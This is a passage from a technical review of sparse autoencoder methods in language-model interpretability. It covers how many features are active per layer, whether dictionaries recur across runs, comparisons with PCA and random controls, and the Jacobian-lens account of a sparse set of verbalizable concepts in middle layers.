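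Lawson and colleagues attribute this to drift, meaning that the vectors change from layer to layer even where the information stays the same. They tried to correct for drift with a learned linear map from each layer to the last, but the pattern remained. Another possible cause is the limit on active latents. If a model adds five features at every layer and removes none, the stream holds 100 features by layer 20, but the autoencoder can represent only 32 of them, so new latents have to displace old ones. Repeating the measurement with a much larger $k$ would show how much of the turnover comes from this limit.

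The reconstructions also suggest that 32 latents are too few. They left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the real vectors at one layer with their reconstructions raised the loss by at least 0.40 in the Pythia models. An increase of 0.40 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a third. In Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose by 1.48, which cuts that probability by more than three quarters. Llama had the most unexplained variance but the smallest increase in loss, 0.35, so unexplained variance is a poor measure of how much useful information is missing.

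*ReSAE* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a related method. It trains each later autoencoder only on the part of the vector that a linear function of an earlier layer cannot predict. In Pythia 1.4B, these autoencoders explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

### Why 64 active features is a setting

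An autoencoder with $k = 64$ has 64 active latents on nearly every vector because the experimenter chose 64. It would also have 64 on Gaussian noise, or on a vector with three real features. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the experimenter sets the number of active latents indirectly, through the strength of a penalty. *AdaptiveK* (2025) varies $k$ with the estimated complexity of the text, but its designers still chose the formula that converts complexity into $k$. Good reconstruction does not validate the choice either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well even when the model's features violate the assumptions behind recovery.

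In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried to measure the number instead. They used sparse coding with an L1 penalty and extended their ratio of the summed to the largest coefficient with a term for reconstruction error:

$$\text{normalized loss} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|}{\lambda\, \max_i |z_i|}$$

In four small BERT models, every layer was sparser by this measure than non-sparse control data. The token embeddings were the sparsest, and the last layers were somewhat sparser than the middle ones. This was early evidence for the hypothesis, but the measure, like the simpler ratio, cannot give estimates above about 20 active features per token. If the middle layers had 200, it would have greatly underestimated the number.

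### Estimating the number

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show why it can be a mistake to choose $k$ by training autoencoders with different values and keeping the smallest that reconstructs well. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first is active alone on 20% of inputs, the second alone on 10%, both together on 30%, and neither on the rest. With $k = 1$, a dictionary of the two true directions misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.30. Replacing the second direction with the one halfway between the two features lowers the average error to 0.05, because the new dictionary is exact for the first feature alone and for both together, and has an error of 0.5 only when the second feature is alone.

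Training favours the wrong dictionary whenever $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active, is too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with five active latents on an artificial dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features with the same limit, but every latent it learned mixed several features. With 18 active latents, some latents were also mixed, but many were correct. Someone comparing dictionaries on a plot of error against $k$ would therefore reject the true one at low $k$.

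The mixing leaves a trace. The two true directions in the first example are perpendicular, whereas the mixed dictionary's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute the average overlap between all pairs of the $n$ directions in a dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

On artificial data, the overlap between latents was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true average of 11 active features. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, also peaked near 200 active latents. For layer 12 of Gemma, almost halfway through its 26 layers, the estimate was about 200 active latents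 with BatchTopK and 250 to 300 with JumpReLU.

These estimates are the closest thing to a measurement so far, but they are rough, because in layer 5 of Gemma the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range above 200 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method more for ruling out bad settings than for finding an exact number. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others were more mixed, so no single setting may suit them all. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents, which is too few on this evidence.

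Two hundred active features would still be a sparse code, at 0.6% of the dictionary, but that number is about 9% of the number of dimensions in Gemma. If the features had random directions and equal strengths, a simple linear read would produce over a thousand false positives with this many active. If the estimate is right, the features must be arranged much better than at random or differ greatly in strength, or the model must work despite many errors.

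Some of the 200 may also be active on most tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents active on more than 10% of tokens and argues that they are real features. A hundred latents, each active on half of all tokens, would account for an average of 50 active latents per token. If those 50 were rare, specific latents instead, the average would be the same, but most tokens would have far fewer active latents in common.

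### Error against k, layer by layer

None of these estimates shows how the number changes with depth, but existing results suggest that deeper layers are harder to rebuild from the same number of latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the autoencoder with the number of active latents closest to 100 for each of 26 layers of a Gemma model. On the study's prompts, the unexplained variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fixed $k$ at 32 for the inputs and outputs of the MLPs in Pythia and generally found worse results in the intermediate layers than in early or late ones.

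More active features would explain this, but so would a dictionary that is too small for the variety of features at that depth. One could separate the explanations by varying both numbers:

1. Remove the first token and any other very long vectors, since a single latent could otherwise explain most of the variance.
2. At each layer, train autoencoders with $k$ from about 16 to 1,000 and with several dictionary sizes.
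3. Plot the unexplained variance against $k$, and do the same for Gaussian data with the same covariance.
4. At each $k$, also measure the overlap between directions and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real vectors.

If the error fell steeply up to some $k$ and then levelled off, and the bend stayed at the same $k$ as the dictionary grew, that $k$ would be a measurement. But there may be no bend. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), an autoencoder study, found that error followed an approximate power law in $k$, which falls smoothly, so no value of $k$ stood out. Mixed latents could also hide a bend by lowering the error at small $k$, so step 4 adds two measures that do not depend on reconstruction error alone.

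The Gemma Scope 2 release includes autoencoders with many combinations of dictionary size and number of active latents for four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth. Researchers could use them to compare the middle layers with later ones without training new dictionaries, although they would need to create the Gaussian controls.

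## Is the sparse code in the model or in the method?

The experimenter sets the number of active latents, so the sparsity of an autoencoder's output is not evidence about the model. Comparisons are better evidence. If the features are in the model, autoencoders trained separately on the same vectors should learn the same directions. Their dictionaries should reconstruct the vectors better than a low-dimensional description of the same size, with little error left. The results should also get clearly worse when the model's weights or the dictionary's directions are random.

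### Agreement between runs

Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points and counted a latent as recurring if another run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions practically never come that close.

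They then ranked the latents by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less often than latents picked at random, the opposite of what one would expect. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

| Model | Top 50 recurring | Top 50, PC1 removed | All latents recurring | All latents, PC1 removed |
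|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

The cause is PC1, which carries most of the variance in these layers because of massive activations. An autoencoder can rebuild PC1 with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other elsewhere. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents can then have the directions

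$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

At $\theta = 60°$ the two directions sum to $v$, so activating both latents at strength $a$ reconstructs a PC1 component of size $a$ without error. Another run can do the same with a different perpendicular direction. The best match between the two pairs then has a cosine of only 0.25, so neither latent counts as recurring. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles per model, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Some dictionaries also had a latent pointing almost exactly along PC1, and this latent appeared in every run.

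The example also explains why tiles rank so high. Removing one of the two tiles leaves an error of squared length $a^2$, as large as the error from removing both, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1. A tile's measured importance thus comes largely from the fact that removing it stops the two tiles from cancelling outside PC1. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In four of the affected models, the loss rose by 88% to 100% of the original increase, even though the reconstruction of PC1 was intact.

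TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it favors neither one aligned latent nor a pair of tiles. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, which needs a total strength of $a$, while the pair needs $a/\cos\theta$, or $2a$ at 60 degrees. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The two-tile example does not fully describe this result, because the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty made different runs learn the same partly aligned latents instead of replacing them with a single aligned latent.

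Their other remedy was to subtract the PC1 component from every vector before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models with the problem, this raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking gave 77.5–96% without retraining, so the original dictionaries already contained important latents that recur.

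Neither repair shows that the whole dictionary is reproducible. With or without PC1, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred in the TopK autoencoders. Tiles are about 1% of the latents, so fixing them could hardly change this figure. In autoencoders that used only a ReLU and an L1 penalty, about 69% to 84% of latents recurred.

However, higher agreement is not always better. PCA gives the same components on every run whether or not the data are sparse. In Pythia-1.4B, a very strong L1 penalty raised agreement across the dictionary from 62.5% to 92.8%, but only eight latents per token stayed active and the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 23% to 54%. Agreement shows that the data and the training objective determine the directions, but this is necessary, not sufficient, for finding the model's features.

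### The same subspace with different axes

Longer training accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 with a billion tokens each, compared with Delisle and Tan's five million. With the same matching threshold, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About half of the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The two studies also differ in dictionary size, so the amount of training may not explain the whole difference. With more training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

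Unstable latents mattered less than stable ones. Removing a random sample of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also active less often, and their automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. These results are compatible with the ranking in which the most important latents fail to recur, because that failure concerns only a few dozen tiles at the very top. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence.

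Two runs can produce completely different latents that span the same space. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two of them. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a new set with the same property, but no new direction has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one. A test for matching latents would find no matches, although both sets describe the plane equally well.

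Gerasimov and colleagues recreated this situation with artificial data, generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. The features in the plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable latents also spanned a smaller space than the stable ones. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main directions of that smaller space in one run described the unstable latents of another run almost as well as their own.

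Spaces this large overlap a good deal by chance, so their overlap should be compared with that of random spaces. Delisle and Tan make this comparison for a related group, the latents with unusually high alignment to PC1. On a scale where identical spaces score 1, the spaces from different runs scored 0.68 in GPT-2, and random spaces of the same size would score 0.59. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the group spans far fewer dimensions, the values were 0.36 and 0.04. The overlap exceeds the chance level in both models, but in GPT-2 most of it would be expected by chance.

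A defender of sparse codes can accept all this by treating some features as small subspaces instead of single directions. Few of these subspaces would be active at once, so the code would still be sparse. But the number of active latents would no longer equal the number of active features, because a single feature could need several latents.

### Sparse dictionaries against principal components

A dictionary should also be a better description than a low-dimensional one, and the usual score is a poor guide to whether it is. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along PC1, and $U$ the unexplained share of the variance, in total, along PC1, and in all other directions. Then

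$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so a dictionary containing only PC1 would explain 99.89% of the total variance, and the ratio is about 890. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance, leaving 0.037% unexplained. Multiplying 0.037% by 890 gives the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1, which is 33%.

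Some published dictionaries have the same problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside PC1 is typically about twice the overall unexplained share. For a collection of Qwen dictionaries, it was about 99 times as large. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the extremely long vectors, which had also been left out of the dictionaries' training. Dictionaries trained on normalized vectors are barely affected.

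Delisle and Tan therefore compared autoencoders with PCA only on the variance outside PC1, giving each method 64 coefficients per token. The fixed version of PCA always used the 64 largest components after PC1, and the flexible version picked the best 64 for each token.

| Model | Unexplained, fixed PCA | Unexplained, flexible PCA | Unexplained, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
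| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The fixed version fails badly, so once PC1 is set aside, no fixed set of 64 directions comes close to describing these layers. The autoencoder also beats the flexible version, so its success cannot come only from choosing directions separately for each token. It does have four times as many directions to choose from, so identifying each one takes two more bits than identifying a principal component. That adds 128 bits for all 64, the size of four 32-bit coefficients, but four more coefficients could not halve the error.

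This is the best evidence for a sparse code so far, but it lacks the control with Gaussian vectors of the same covariance. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions might beat flexible PCA even on such vectors.

### Random weights and random directions

A trained model should also give better results than an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it, then tried to tell from the description which highlighted tokens really activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The reconstructions were often about as good, too.

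One explanation is that the sparsity comes from the text. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, $x = Az$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WA)\,z$$

The directions change, but the code $z$ stays exactly as sparse, even if $W$ is random. Random layers may also add some sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a small random network with a ReLU, the output was easier to code sparsely than the input. Good scores for a trained model therefore don't show that it learned a sparse code.

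These results also don't show that the method finds a sparse code everywhere. In another version of the experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it occurred, so a word had no consistent vector. The descriptions became almost useless, and the reconstructions were often much worse. In trained models, latents in later layers typically respond to a wider range of tokens than those in early layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in random models they respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Earlier studies of chess-playing models and one-layer language models found clear differences between trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

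Agreement between runs separates the two cases better than descriptions do. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 with random weights, and the large stable group almost disappeared over a wide range of matching thresholds. If the random network merely passed on a sparse code from the text, we would expect separate runs to recover it. The result suggests that much of what an autoencoder finds in a random network is arbitrary, and that training gives the vectors a structure that determines many of the directions the autoencoder finds.

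Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 latents. One version had a dictionary of random, fixed directions. Another let each direction move during training, as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. With about 160 active latents, the second version scored about the same as ordinary autoencoders on automatic descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and on editing facts such as the country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

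The restricted dictionary is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions rarely have a cosine as high as 0.1 with a given target, so the restricted dictionary can still learn a lot about the model's features. The version with fixed directions is the cleaner control, and it did worse than an ordinary autoencoder on two of the tests. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73.

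Fixed random directions did as well as trained ones at identifying a property such as a text's sentiment from a single latent, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. Success on this test is therefore not evidence that the directions come from the model rather than the method.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct their input well have found the right features. They built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with 20 active in each vector on average and some features far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other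 types almost none.

This test is harsh because the vectors had only 100 dimensions. By the compressed-sensing formula $k\log(m/k)$, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 101 if the constant is 1. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which may leave more room. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the information was present in that case and the other designs failed to recover it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the approach itself.

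### Dense and curved features

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, were flaws of the method. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* lists a token's position in the text and the model's uncertainty among the properties these latents represent. Every token has a position and some uncertainty, so there is no reason for such properties to be sparse.

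Dense latents can also come in pairs with opposite directions, and Delisle and Tan note that some pairs in Gemma dictionaries align with PC1. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that takes both signs needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. If the quantity is positive on half the tokens and negative on the rest, each latent is active on half the tokens. The autoencoder therefore splits one quantity that varies across all tokens into two features that are each active only some of the time.

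In Qwen-2.5-7B, such directions take up much of the code. Delisle and Tan found that on ordinary tokens, an average of 27 of the 64 active latents were more than slightly aligned with PC1. The dictionary contains only about 106 such latents, so on average each is active on roughly a quarter of tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, only one to three of the active latents on an ordinary token were aligned this way. The same setting of 64 active latents therefore leaves about 37 for everything else in Qwen and more than 60 in GPT-2.

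Some features are dense, which rules out the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is rare. A weaker version is still possible, in which the stream is the sum of a small dense part and a large sparse one. Removing PC1 before training separates out one dense direction. This reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models.

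Curved features pose a different problem, because an autoencoder assumes that each feature has a fixed direction and varies only in strength. If a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with 23:00 next to midnight, the direction changes with the time. An autoencoder with eight evenly spaced latents, one active at a time, misses about 5% of the vector's squared length on average. With 32 latents it misses about 0.3%, but it splits a single continuous feature into 32 separate ones.

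The autoencoder can also describe every point on the circle exactly by combining two latents, and many different sets of latents can do this. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that features with several dimensions have many equally valid dictionaries, so we should expect different runs to learn different dictionaries. This argument favours small subspaces as the units of the code. But it does not show how many features in language models are curved, and a few circles among thousands of ordinary directions would change little.

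### What the sparse code leaves out

With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many weaker sparse features that the 64-latent limit excluded. In GPT-2, the unexplained share fell from 18.3% with 32 active latents to 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128. It also fell from 14.9% to 13.1% when they doubled the dictionary size and kept 64 latents active. The steady decline is consistent with a model that has more than 128 active features, but also with a dense remainder that any additional latent can reduce a little.

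The part missing from the reconstructions has a limited effect on the model. Replacing the original vectors with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 8% to 21%. These tests used the same kind of Wikipedia text as the training, so the loss may rise more on other text.

Engels and colleagues, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that a linear function of the original vector predicts much of the error, so the error is not simply random noise. It likely contains leftover structure, but this finding does not show what that structure is. If an autoencoder returned every vector at 90% of its length, its error would be perfectly predictable, and its only fault would be that its latents were too weak. Sparse features that the autoencoder missed could also be predictable from the vector.

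*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a reason to expect that the missing part includes something important. The 2026 paper models a vector from a passage of written-out reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a cue that appears in most such passages, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, spread evenly over $n$ directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for $v_1$ and one for each of the $n$ directions, and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ determines the code. The expected energy that the code keeps from the varying part is then at most

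$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. The bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

To see why, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the penalty lowers every coefficient by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy. If the varying part has four directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.5, and it keeps about half of its energy. With 100 directions, the coefficients are typically about 0.1, so most of them become zero and only about 1% of the energy is left. The varying part starts with the same total energy in both cases. The paper proves a similar result for TopK.

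The experiments started with the 100 latents per configuration that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text, in middle and later layers of several models. For 45% to 90% of these latents, inserting a few of the tokens most associated with the latent into ordinary text was enough to raise its activity. The researchers then used a language model to look for counterexamples for 248 latents that had not responded. For each, it found ordinary texts that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning that did not, so none of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

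The 45% to 90% range includes weak effects, and each latent's classification depends on its strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of latents showed large effects. The standard is also strict, since a real reasoning feature could reasonably respond to words that usually signal reasoning. The researchers limit their conclusion to single latents and accept that reasoning may be spread over many latents or encoded nonlinearly.

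The theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes that the varying part is Gaussian and therefore has no sparse structure. If each way of writing out the reasoning instead activated a few strong features from a large set, the same penalty would keep most of them. The theorem proves that a sparse method would lose dense, high-dimensional information if the middle layers contain it, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

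## The case for a small set of verbalizable concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compute, for each token in a model's vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. Each direction is therefore tied to a token from the start, whereas researchers have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's directions after it has learned them. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they mainly studied, they find about 25 of these directions active at a time. They argue that these carry the concepts the model can name on request or use as unspoken steps in reasoning.

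The active set changes with the text and with depth. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reaches the top of the list, "42" follows a few layers later, and "49" gets there only in the final layers.

This is the most specific claim that the middle layers, unlike the others, contain a sparse code. It applies to only a small part of each vector, since over 90% of the variance lies outside the active directions.

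### The Jacobian lens

Suppose one adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The later layers pass the change on, and the final-layer vector at the same or a later token $t'$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction stands for a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries state how much each coordinate of the final vector changes per unit change in each coordinate of the earlier one. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

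$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model turns a final vector into token scores by normalizing it and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If we ignore the normalization, $\delta$ changes the scores by $W_U J_\ell\,\delta$ on average. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token and is called that token's lens vector. The dot product of $\delta$ with the lens vector for "spider" estimates how much $\delta$ raises the score of "spider", on average across texts, at the current position or later ones.

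The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Moving the stream towards "spider" raises the score of "eight" when the text asks how many legs an animal has, but not in most other texts. This effect should therefore largely vanish from the average, while the tendency to mention spiders remains.

To read a vector $h_\ell$, the lens replaces all later layers with the matrix $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output step:

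$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the output step directly to an intermediate layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably in every set, but only by a modest margin on two-step factual questions. The two methods largely agree in later layers.

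### Counting the active directions

A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can span the whole stream and almost any vector is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximate a vector by a sum of at most $k$ lens vectors with no negative weights, as in a sparse code over learned features. The J-space is the set of all such sums. With $k = 1$, it consists of rays from the origin, one per token. With $k = 2$, it also contains the wedge between each pair of rays. Each choice of $k$ tokens gives a cone with up to $k$ dimensions, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It resembles a union of subspaces, except that a vector pointing directly away from "spider" does not count as a negative amount of "spider". With 100,000 tokens and $k = 25$, there are about $6 \times 10^{99}$ cones.

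Checking every combination of lens vectors is impossible, so the researchers use gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time and adjusts the weights. The result is less repetitive than the 25 highest-scoring tokens because once "big" is in the combination, for example, adding "bigger" improves the fit less.

The limit $k$ is partly a choice, and the experiments use 10, 16 or 25. To find out how many lens vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues increase $k$ until the next lens vector improves the reconstruction less than the next direction from an equally large random set. The resulting count is near zero in the first third of the layers and then levels off at a median of about 25.

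In a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would capture about 7% of a vector's squared norm. The lens vectors explain an additional 10% of the variance at most, beyond what the random set explains.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because lens vectors that lie along high-variance directions would outperform them even without sparse structure. Gaussian vectors with the same covariance would be a stricter control.

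Twenty-five active directions may also represent fewer than 25 separate concepts. In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted how many appeared among the top 25 lens tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared when the researchers pooled all middle layers, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, the top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the category changed from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

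These results suggest that many lens vectors together represent one idea, such as "animals". If they strengthen and weaken together, the code has far fewer than 25 independent quantities. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at a few dozen concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the tests on unrelated words. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and colleagues, also suggests that redundant tokens may inflate the count, and that the contents may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of independent items.

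### Where the band begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100, and place the band between about 38 and 92. Before layer 38, the lens's scores across the vocabulary look roughly Gaussian, and the top token persists from one position to the next no more often than chance. Within the band, a few tokens stand out and often stay on top across several positions. In the last few layers, the lens's top tokens become the model's predictions for the next token.

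All these measures rely on the lens, which may fail in early layers, where its vectors lie in a small subspace and the average Jacobian has to approximate many more layers of computation. To find the boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the vectors produced by the two unmixed embeddings.

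In early layers, the position of the vector's J-space component changed roughly in proportion to the mixture of the two countries. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply at some threshold. This is good evidence that processing changes around this depth, regardless of what the lens can detect. But the switch sharpened gradually, over roughly layers 21 to 42. The rest of the vector also developed a sharp switch, though somewhat later, so the change is not unique to the J-space.

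The upper boundary is less clear, because lens vectors seem to change their role within the band. In one test, a sentence implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. The later vectors seem closer to an intention to say the word, while the earlier ones carry information that the model can use for other purposes, such as avoiding the word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled definition separating the two roles.

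### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchange two of them during a run. Let the columns of $V$ be the lens vectors of the current concept and its replacement. With $V^{+}$ as the pseudoinverse of $V$, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of each lens vector in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $h$ contains 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", after the swap it contains 0.5 units of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". The part of $h$ perpendicular to both lens vectors stays the same.

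In the first test, the model had to pick an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens vector for its choice with the vector for an item outside its ten most likely answers brought that item into the top five in 88% of trials. By itself this is unsurprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

A stricter version starts from concept vectors obtained without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the stream vector just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens-vector part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping only this part brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only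 the remainder.

The second test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the question or the answer. For 90 such questions, the researchers derived a vector for the intermediate concept from other texts that implied that concept. The part of this vector made of 25 lens vectors held about 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often each swap succeeded. A swap succeeded in the first test if the new item reached the top five, and in the second if the new answer came first.

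| Test | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

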